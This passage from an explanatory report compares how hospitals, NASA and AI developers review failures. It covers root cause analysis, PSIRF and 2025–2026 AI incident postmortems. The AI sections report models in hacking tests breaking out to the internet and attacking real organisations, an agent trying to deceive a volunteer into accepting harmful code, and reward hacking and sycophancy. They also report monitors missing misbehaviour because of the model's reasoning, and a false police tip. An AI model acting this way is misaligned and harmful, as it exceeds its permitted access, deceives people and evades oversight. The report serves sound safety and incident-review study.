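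In a review, the bias can make a reasonable choice look like an obvious error. The resident in the invented case was called about a fast heart rate three nights after a bowel operation and ordered fluids and a painkiller. Suppose that out of 100 such patients, 90 are in pain or short of fluid and ten have a leak. The resident's choice is right for the 90. A conference that picks cases because they went badly reviews only the other ten, where the heart rate looks like a clear warning. Ten leaks in 100 may still justify scanning every such patient, but the department can't decide that from one patient who had a leak.

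Hindsight also makes a review less useful. If the danger looks obvious afterward, the only lesson is that somebody should have paid attention. Fischhoff points out that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them will find little reason to change their beliefs.

The usual remedy is to reconstruct what people knew at each moment, using records made at the time:

| Moment | What the resident knew | What he did not know |
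|---|---|---|
| Third night | Heart rate of 118, blood pressure steady, "routine" on the handover sheet | The surgeon had found the join difficult |
| Next morning | The patient seemed a little better | Whether the join was leaking |
| Fifth day | Fever and confusion | Nothing important, once the scan showed the leak |

The reviewers then ask what a competent colleague would have done with only the information in the middle column. The last column shows which information the hospital had but failed to pass on. People are bad at ignoring an outcome they know, so a better test would be to give the notes from the third night to doctors who have not heard how the case ended. Even they may guess that something went wrong, as United's pilots may have done when the airline asked them to interpret the Dulles approach chart.

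### Stopping at one cause

Hospitals usually investigate serious events by root cause analysis, which traces an incident to its underlying causes in order to choose corrective actions. A small team collects records, interviews staff, puts the events in order and works backwards. A popular way to work backwards is the "five whys", which comes from the carmaker Toyota. The team asks why the event happened, then why that cause arose, and so on, about five times.

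Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, applies the method to a nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient, and gets three different answers:

| Successive answers to "why?" | Where the questions end |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the wristband; it was missing; the ward's printer was broken; a label had jammed | The printer is badly designed |
| The wristband was missing; the printer was broken; the hospital had bought an unreliable one; it chooses "non-clinical" equipment carelessly | Nobody regards such equipment as important to safety |
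| Two patients with similar names shared a room; staff could not rearrange the beds; there were too few nurses; some had caught norovirus; colleagues had skipped infection control | The ward's culture is to "just get the job done" |

All three chains are reasonable, but one would lead the hospital to replace a printer, another to change how it buys equipment, and the third to try to reform a whole ward. The "root" in each is where the team stopped asking why. Card also shows a fuller diagram of the same error, with 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors.

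The last answer is not necessarily the best place to act, either. If the nurse could not give a drug without scanning the patient's wristband, the jammed printer might delay the drug, but the wrong patient would be much less likely to receive it. That fix addresses the first answer, that someone failed to check.

Trainers often teach the five whys with a story that Card reports is largely wrong. In the story, a monument in Washington was wearing away because of harsh cleaning. It needed cleaning because of pigeons, which came for the spiders, which came for the midges, which came for the lights. According to Card, the monument was the Lincoln Memorial, water caused the damage, and pigeons had nothing to do with it. Turning on the lights an hour later did cut the number of midges by about 85%, but tourists who had travelled a long way to take photographs complained, and the lights went back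 on.

Peerally and colleagues add that teams may have practical reasons to stop early. Other dangerous industries often use expert investigators, but hospitals mostly rely on local staff working to a deadline. When the article appeared, this was 60 days in Britain and 45 in the United States. Staff also have to keep working with the people they interview. They may settle on a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes the hospital cannot fix, such as a supplier's badly designed equipment. Once the report is finished, everyone can treat the matter as closed.

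Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised both Perrow and the Berkeley school, instead asks which controls should have prevented the accident and why they failed. Investigators identify everyone responsible for safety, from the nurse at the bedside to the managers who buy equipment and the regulator above them. They work out what each person or body should have done, what information they had, and why their actions seemed sensible. In Card's example, they would ask whether the purchasing department had been told about the jammed labels. If not, replacing this printer would not stop the department from buying another bad one.

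This method makes it harder to end the analysis at the nurse's error, but it takes time and training that few wards have. It can also produce a long list of failed controls without showing which to fix first. Mapping who controls what works better in a chemical plant than on a hospital ward, where staff constantly improvise.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, thinks investigators should pay more attention to that improvisation. He proposes studying how work normally succeeds, because people cope with shortages and surprises by making small adjustments, and accidents come from the same adjustments. On a ward with a broken printer, nurses may give hundreds of drugs correctly because they know their patients' faces. An investigator who learned this would see why an agency nurse, who doesn't know the patients, is more likely to make a mistake. The surgical teams in Leiden do something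 similar when they review every patient leaving hospital.

Leveson has objected that Hollnagel caricatures existing practice, since engineers have long studied how systems work when nothing goes wrong. A more serious problem is that normal work can succeed by luck. The nurses on that ward take a risk every time they skip the wristband check, even if most doses go right. Studying normal work is most useful when investigators also ask how close it came to going wrong.

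No trial has shown that either approach prevents more accidents than root cause analysis. A hospital with a few weeks to review one drug error would do better just by following several chains of causes instead of one.

### Choosing weak actions

After the first cataract error, the investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating theatre and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for choosing the right lens. It also trained staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double checks. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the theatre. The error happened again a year later, when the surgeon chose the wrong lens.

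The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) ranks corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The "2" in RCA2 stands for "action", which its designers thought the old name neglected. The ranking itself comes from the US veterans' hospitals, which adapted it in 2001 from rules for protecting workers:

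| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong | Connectors that fit only the right tube; barcodes for giving drugs; removing unnecessary steps |
| Intermediate | Checklists; software alerts; extra staff at busy times; practice in a simulator |
| Weak | Double checks; warning labels; new policies; ordinary training |

The ranking is a sensible guide, but it has oddities. For example, it counts visible involvement by senior leaders as a strong action, although a tired nurse can still make the same mistake after the chief executive visits the ward. Weak actions can also be useful. Staff need training to use a new barcode scanner, and a warning label may be all a hospital can manage at short notice. RCA2 asks each team to propose at least one action of intermediate strength or better.

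Hospitals often have not done so. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 analyses from a large teaching hospital in New York State, covering 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed any solution. A team could close a case by finding that staff had met the standard of care and that no action was needed. The 106 analyses contained 499 proposals:

| Kind of solution | Share of proposals |
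|---|---|
| Training | 20.0% |
| Changes to a process | 19.6% |
| Reminders of an existing policy | 15.2% |
| New or changed policies | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 6.8% |
| Changes to the building or surroundings | 4.8% |
| Changes to computer systems | 4.6% |

Training and reminders made up about 35%, and new policies and counselling bring the total to half. Process changes are harder to classify, because some remove a hazard and others just give people another instruction. After one operation in which a sponge was left inside a patient, the team said that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". It blamed human error and proposed going over the policy again at staff meetings.

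Surgeons and others left objects inside patients 25 times in those eight years, or roughly once in every 11,000 operations at about 35,000 operations a year. Kellogg and colleagues think such events kept happening because the solutions were weak. That is plausible, but the count alone can't prove it, because there might have been more cases without the solutions. The researchers also note that no trial has tested whether such analyses, or the actions they lead to, prevent harm.

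Weak actions are popular because they are easy to complete. A ward manager can send a reminder the same day, without asking anyone for money, and report it as done before the deadline. Replacing a machine takes months and requires money from another budget. Hospitals do not always carry out even the easy actions. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of what their analyses recommend.

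RCA2 recommends giving each action to one named person who has the authority to carry it out, with a date and a way to measure the result. The cataract hospital could have rewritten its poster like this:

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Remind staff to check the lens twice | Install a locked cabinet that scans the patient's wristband and releases only the lens ordered for that patient |
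| Person responsible | All theatre staff | The head of theatres, who controls the budget |
| Deadline | None | Working in every eye theatre by 1 June |
| Measure | Staff have signed the new protocol | Monthly counts of blocked lenses and of overrides |

Wrong lenses are too rare for the hospital to judge the cabinet by counting them. Blocked lenses are near misses, so counting those would show fairly soon whether the cabinet was catching anything. Overrides matter because the drug cabinet in the Vaught case also had an override, and people there used it routinely. The new cabinet would not help if someone had ordered the wrong lens, and it might make staff less likely to question the order.

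The cabinet might cost more than it is worth. RCA2 tells teams to recommend the best action they can think of anyway and let the hospital's leaders decide whether it is worth the cost. If the leaders refuse, they should record why, so that the team can propose something else.

### Forgetting what the review found

An organisation can investigate a disaster thoroughly, spend years on reforms and still repeat it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003. Each had a crew of seven, and nobody survived. The technical causes were different, but the histories were similar:

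| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | Hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets | Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle |
| First seen | Second shuttle flight, 1981 | First shuttle flight, 1981 |
| What the design allowed | No damage to the seals | No such impacts |
| Engineers' last request | Wait for warmer weather | Get pictures of the wing |

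The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the first accident for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. When engineers first found damaged seals, they analysed the problem, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The shuttle came back, which seemed to confirm their judgement, so slightly worse damage on a later flight also seemed acceptable. Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept a departure from the standard as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

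The same thing happened with foam. It came off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and NASA came to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece dented one of the booster rockets. NASA launched two more flights, the second of them Columbia's, before anyone had finished explaining why this had happened.

In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. The Challenger commission had called for a stronger, independent safety office, and NASA created one, but many safety staff still depended for their funding on the shuttle programme whose decisions they were meant to question. The astronaut Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, said she heard echoes of Challenger. As with many of the Army's filed lessons, recording the findings did not ensure that the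 problems were fixed.

The normalisation of deviance is easier to see after a crash. Engineers on any complicated project accept many small faults, most of which never hurt anyone, and people tend to call this "deviance" only when it ends badly. In Fischhoff's terms, the dented booster looks like a clear signal now because everyone knows about the wing. But NASA could have learned more without hindsight. After the accident, the board had researchers fire a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a large hole. NASA could have run that test years earlier. Engineers who accept a fault can also write down in advance what result would make them stop flying, so that they don't relax the limit after each safe landing.

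### England's attempt at reform

England's National Health Service (NHS) has changed its rules to deal with several of these problems. Under the old Serious Incident Framework, hospitals had to investigate every event above a certain threshold of seriousness, usually by root cause analysis. For *Closing investigations*, researchers interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The staff said pressure to grade harm and close cases on time often got in the way of learning.

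The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) replaced it. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) says that PSIRF was introduced in August 2022 and that trusts had to follow it from autumn 2023. Trusts no longer have to investigate every event that causes harm. Each trust writes a plan that sets out which events it will investigate fully and which it will handle in other ways, such as a team review or a debrief. In *PSIRF a fundamental shift in how the NHS responds*, from HSSIB, England's national body for health safety investigations, a former head of a hospital safety team says that staff learned little from repeated investigations of similar events and welcomes the end of them.

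Suppose a hospital has 100 falls in a year. Under the old rules, it might have written many separate reports, each recommending more careful supervision. Under the new rules, it can study all the falls together, investigate two or three in depth and use the time saved to change the wards. The risk is that it cuts back on investigations without making those changes. The Response Study, a national research project that followed the reform from 2022 to 2026, also warned that the new freedom might affect fairness. A family whose case the hospital decides not to investigate may never learn why a relative was hurt.

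HSSIB's 2025 review, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, draws on trusts' investigation reports and feedback from hundreds of staff who attended HSSIB's courses. Staff liked the move away from blaming individuals, but many lacked the skill and support to use the new methods. Some trusts had set up teams of dedicated investigators, while in others staff attended training in their own time. Investigators who were short of time still relied on written statements instead of talking to the people involved. HSSIB has some interest in recommending more training because it runs courses, but the complaint about time has little to do with training.

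HSSIB also found that trusts now use after-action reviews for many events that would once have led to an investigation. It wants trusts to train facilitators properly and to let them practise.

There is much less evidence on whether patients are safer. The Response Study's *Work Package 3* surveyed NHS organisations in 2023 and 2025, but the surveys covered how organisations were putting the framework into practice. Patient Safety Learning, which analysed the plans of 13 trusts, has called for a full evaluation. In mental healthcare, *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* notes that few studies have followed an investigation through to an improvement that reduced harm.

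*PSIRF in the independent sector*, from the private providers' trade body, IHPN, gives one encouraging example. A provider reviewed all its inpatient falls together and looked for shared causes, such as trips to the toilet and low blood pressure after surgery. Falls dropped from 36 in one year to 14 in the next, or from 3.5 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of inpatient care. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce, but the provider may have started the project after an unusually bad year. The remaining falls were not significantly less severe.

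Since all trusts had to adopt the framework at about the same time, researchers have no obvious group of hospitals to compare them with. They may have a better chance of finding a comparison group among family doctors' practices. Beaumont (2026), in *PSIRF not a ‘one-size-fits-all’ approach*, reports that more than 200 practices are piloting the framework and that more will join in 2027. If the NHS chose the next practices at random from those willing to take part, researchers could compare them with those still waiting and find out whether investigating fewer events in more depth leads to less harm.

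## How have AI developers reviewed their own failures?

As software companies, AI developers inherited their way of reviewing failures from the engineers who keep websites running. After an outage, those engineers write a postmortem and usually promise not to blame anyone in it. This format works well for a crashed server but less well for a model that has behaved badly, as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found in the summer of 2026.

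### The blameless postmortem

In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described how the company let engineers who had contributed to an outage explain it without fear of punishment. They recounted what they did and when, what effects followed, and what they had expected and assumed. Allspaw reasoned that their actions must have made sense to them at the time, and that Etsy could not prevent a repeat without learning why. He took the idea largely from safety research in aviation and medicine, including Sidney Dekker's.

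Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) made the format widely known. Google's engineers decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data, so nobody has to argue about it afterwards. The document usually has these parts:

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Summary and impact | What broke, for how long, and how many users it affected |
| Timeline | What happened and what the engineers did, by the minute |
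| Causes and trigger | The underlying faults, and the event that set them off |
| Detection | How the engineers found out |
| Lessons | What went well, what went badly, and where the team got lucky |
| Action items | Each planned change, with a named owner |

To fill in the entry for luck, the team has to look for ways the accident could easily have been worse. If the service recovered only because an expert happened to be awake, the next outage may last much longer.

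Software engineers have better evidence about their failures than most hospitals do, because their systems keep detailed logs. They can also often stop a failure within minutes by restoring the previous version. But their alarms mostly detect pages that fail to load, so they don't go off when a language model gets worse or more flattering but still answers every question.

### Two product failures in 2025

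On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

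OpenAI's automated tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the only evidence was testers' judgement, to test for flattery, to try updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small changes.

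A test for flattery will catch flattery even when nobody is worried about it. Listening to testers, as promised, could catch problems that nobody has thought of yet, but this depends on someone being willing to delay a product because a tester feels that something is wrong.

Anthropic's failure that summer was a fault in the machinery rather than in the model. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped:

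| Fault | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long documents | 5 August | Worse answers, for 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour |
| Anthropic misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
| New code exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for the chips | 25 August | Errors in how the model chose its next word |

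Users complained for weeks before Anthropic understood why. The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to the affected model. On 29 August a routine change to how the company distributed traffic greatly increased that share. Complaints jumped, but nobody immediately connected them to the change. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users had complained about. Each bug produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

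Anthropic said it would write more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems customers use, and build tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. In both cases, people had noticed a problem while the figures still looked normal.

### A search prompted by somebody else's accident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested on their hacking ability. Developers run such tests before releasing a model to learn how dangerous it could be, and they switch off the usual safeguards to see its full abilities.

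Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, which are stored records of what a model was told, wrote and did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

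| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its search and stopped all its hacking tests the same day |
| 24 July | It identified the three incidents |
| 27 July | It notified the company that had built the tests and contacted the victims |
| 30 July | It published its first report |
| August | It found a fourth incident, which the search had missed |
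| 9 September | It published a second report and withdrew its first explanation |

Much of this is what a safety specialist would hope for. Anthropic investigated because of another company's accident. TWA had no chance to do the same in 1974 because United's warning never reached its crews. Two of the victims had not noticed the intrusion and might never have learned of it. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. The company stopped the tests before it knew how bad the problem was, and it asked other developers to search their own records. But it might have told the victims sooner, since it identified the incidents on a Friday and got in touch on the Monday.

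The report also explains the organisational failure. In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and the instructions said there was no internet access. But the connection was open, because Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which had built the tests, had misunderstood each other. Neither knew this until the search. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking the connections beforehand, watching the tests as they ran, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It does not blame Irregular. Citing "a blameless postmortem culture", it says it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

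### The explanation that did not last

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. Claude had been told in its instructions that there was no internet, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly described the outside world as a simulation. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own dispositions).

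A model's written reasoning need not match what determines its actions, but Anthropic treated Claude's reasoning much as Etsy treated an engineer's account of what he had assumed. This was a natural mistake for people used to postmortems. At Etsy, the engineer's account was usually the best evidence available, and protecting him from punishment made it more honest.

In its report of 9 September, Anthropic said it had been too confident in July, when its only evidence of Claude's beliefs was Claude's own account of them. Its researchers had since re-run the models from points in the transcripts with details changed, and had examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. In the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the model mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer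 that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Some of the evidence against the first explanation was already in the July report. It describes Mythos 5 reasoning that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet was real. The model then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic said in July that this conduct fell short of what it wanted, but still classified the incidents mainly as operational.

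Anthropic drew another conclusion too early in its July report. It listed among its reasons for "cautious optimism" that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When researchers later re-ran that model from the same transcript, it continued the attack in more than half of the runs. It may therefore have stopped the first time by luck, which Google's postmortems record under a separate heading.

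A company that investigates itself has some interest in what it finds. An open connection is easier to fix than a model's dispositions, and easier to explain to customers. Nothing shows that this influenced Anthropic, which gives haste as the reason and published the correction within six weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an intermediate account published on 31 August, had already named both faults in the models' behaviour. Still, readers who saw only the July report got the explanation that was more comfortable for the company. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for METR's own investigation.

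The correction did Anthropic little harm compared with waiting until September to publish anything. The victims and other developers with similar tests needed to know at once. Air crash investigators handle the same conflict between speed and accuracy by publishing the facts within 30 days and the cause perhaps a year later. Anthropic could likewise have published the facts and left open the question of what Claude believed.

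### Four hundred and eighty-one million transcripts

Staff found the fourth incident by accident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It was in a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet and that the July search had missed. Anthropic explains that it had relied on AI agents for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In one of the missed runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems, so the problem had begun at least three months earlier than Anthropic had thought.

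The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Testing whether a search finds known cases again is sensible, but four cases make a weak test. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. There is also reason for caution about using Claude as the reviewer. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated,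 the same mistake as in the July report. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### A decision that users would have liked

The September report also examines how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company made two versions, one trained with tasks designed to teach restraint and one without. In one such task, the assignment was impossible and the model was rewarded only for admitting that it could not complete it. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there were some signs that the restraint tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic chose the version trained without them.

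Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake, made with imperfect information, and no longer thinks the tasks were the main cause of the laziness. To test the effect, researchers resumed training from a midway point with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Hospitals can't rerun a patient's treatment this way to see whether a different decision would have helped. But the scores come from simulated tests, so they can't establish that including the tasks would have prevented the incident.

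The decision is similar to OpenAI's in April 2025, in that both companies chose a version that people enjoyed using despite a faint warning. Anthropic's choice was easier to defend, because its warning could have been due to chance and nobody then knew how Mythos 5 would behave during a hacking test. Even so, OpenAI had published its lesson long before Mythos 5 appeared, so publishing a lesson evidently doesn't ensure that another company applies it or recognises that it is relevant.

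### The British institute's report

Five days after Anthropic's first report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In ten runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, most seriously by trying to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. Nine of these runs used Claude Mythos 5, and the other used an OpenAI model. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

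On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had built monitoring for the test itself, and AISI admits that its general monitoring caught the behaviour after the fact.

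The two reports treat causes differently. Unlike Irregular's tests, AISI's had internet access on purpose, so there was no broken setting to blame. The institute lists several contributing factors instead:

- The agent kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task.
- In a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed.
- Internet access was open, and no dedicated monitoring was running.
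- Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, since this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

AISI acknowledges that the faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway. It also says that it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, whereas Anthropic was much more confident in July with the same kind of evidence.

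The report's most useful point is that AISI had judged, with earlier models, that the benefit of realistic tests outweighed the risk of open internet access, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The judgement was probably right at the time, because a weak model with an internet connection can do little damage, but every test that ended safely would have made the arrangement look sounder. NASA went through something similar with the foam on its shuttles, except that the foam stayed the same while AI models became more capable every few months. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard there. It would also help if each such judgement expired at a set point, such as when the next model arrives.

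According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the platforms on which contractors help to train Claude. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It also said, rightly, that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar gaps it didn't know about. Hospitals' reports seldom include this inference.

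### A warning that stayed with one team

OpenAI published its full review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It says that in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team had seen an agent communicating in ways it should not have and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who led the response did not understand the significance of those observations. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests resume. Within days the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI found out on 19 July, when a security alert led to an investigation.

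OpenAI had the information all along, as the FAA did before the crash near Dulles. The company concedes that it is judging the early signals with hindsight. Judging the May team fairly would require knowing how many other oddities researchers noticed that spring and how many came to nothing. The July response is harder to excuse, because by then the company had an outage to explain and a reason to ask whether anyone had seen anything like it.

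OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of justification on those who want to continue, whereas it usually falls on whoever wants to interrupt, as it did on the first officer of Flight 173.

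### What the incident reports changed

Anthropic set out its corrective actions on 31 August and asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt the same practices. They vary in strength, by the ranking that American hospitals use:

| Action | How much it depends on people or on the model |
|---|---|
| Test environments have no internet connection by default | Very little, once somebody has built them |
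| Software blocks an attempt to leave the environment, ends the run and alerts a person | Little, provided the software recognises the attempt |
| Testers verify the settings before every evaluation | Somebody has to do it properly each time |
| Testers confirm that the task can be solved | The same |
| The instructions state what is off limits | The model has to comply |

The check that a task is solvable addresses a problem all three organisations had. Agents at OpenAI were stuck on problems that none of its models had solved, some of AISI's instructions were faulty, and one of Anthropic's models could not reach its intended target. A model that cannot succeed by permitted means has more reason to try others.

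Anthropic also wants the instructions to give an order, such as not to access the internet, instead of stating that there is no access. If the statement is wrong, as it was in Irregular's tests, the order still applies. This change is easy and worth making, but it works only if the model follows the order.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking software reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because the company built the software after studying those incidents. The cataract hospital's locked cabinet would likewise have prevented the earlier wrong-lens error. A better test would use misbehaviour the designers had not seen.

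### Mistakes found during training

Some of the most informative reviews were of models not yet released. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the results. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved version from before the habit appeared, and corrected the tasks. The review of this near miss led to a strong action, one that removed the habit so that nobody had to watch for it.

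By spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired task to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults ranging from exploitable scoring to breakage, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

The weak point of the freeze was that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It would help to find out first how many of the warnings were false, because people who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore warnings, and stricter rules alone won't change that.

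Anthropic suspects that faults it failed to remove contributed to the summer's incidents, and that removing others prevented worse ones. It tested part of this by training a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model behaved far worse than the company's released models. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but not how much they contributed in July.

Before the freeze, Anthropic had also discovered that some training runs were accidentally scoring the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this, because a model that loses points for what it writes may learn to hide its actual reasoning, much as hospital staff may hide errors if a manager punishes them for reporting them. Anthropic traced the mistake to several faulty settings and, when it rebuilt the system, added technical safeguards to make a repeat less likely.

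### The October disclosures

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes another set of cases, all of which the company considered much less severe than the earlier incidents. In these cases Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction or submitting a form. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the impact as minimal. It said the report was part of an effort to publish such accounts more often, without waiting for the release of a new model.

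A developer's review can be inadequate even when the incident is minor. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a police form with an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated 18 July and that the police system marked it as spam. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

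The tip was submitted five days before Anthropic began its July search, which covered only hacking tests. It came from an ordinary web task, in which nobody expected trouble. The instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. Whoever wrote that list had clearly thought about the risks but left out the one that mattered, which is a good argument against relying on such lists.

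*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches attempts to bypass site limits. In the meantime, its tests are less realistic, and a model that behaves well on a copy of the web may not do so on the live web.

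## How can investigators find out why an AI model acted as it did?

Investigators can test whether a particular line in a transcript affected what an AI model did. They copy the transcript up to a chosen moment, edit the line, and run the model again from there as many times as their budget allows. The investigators of Flight 173 had the cockpit recording, but they couldn't rerun the flight to find out whether the captain would have landed in time if his engineer had told him that the fuel would last less than fourteen minutes.

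A transcript also usually contains the model's written reasoning, whereas a cockpit microphone picks up only what the crew says aloud. But the reasoning may misstate why the model acted, as Anthropic found after its July report. A large incident may also produce more transcripts than anyone can read.

### Four methods and their limits

In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic used four methods:

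| Method | What the researchers do | Limits that Anthropic states |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Go through what the model wrote before each action | Models don't always write down everything that affects them |
| Follow-up questions | Stop the transcript at some point and ask the model about its situation | The wording of the question changes the answer, and the answer may be biased |
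| Resampling | Edit the transcript, run the model on from there and count what it does | The edits and simulated replies are not quite like the original test, and earlier bad behaviour stays in the transcript and may carry on |
| Inspecting internal activity | Use tools that turn the model's internal activity into words | One tool can make things up, and the other gives only scores for single words |

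The last method uses two Anthropic tools to examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to process text. One tool writes a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent. The other measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This preference is strange after the mistake in July, because both methods work only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. Resampling is more sensitive to how researchers set it up, but it is the only one of the four methods that tests a possible cause of an action by changing that cause.

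### Could Mythos 5 tell that the internet was real?

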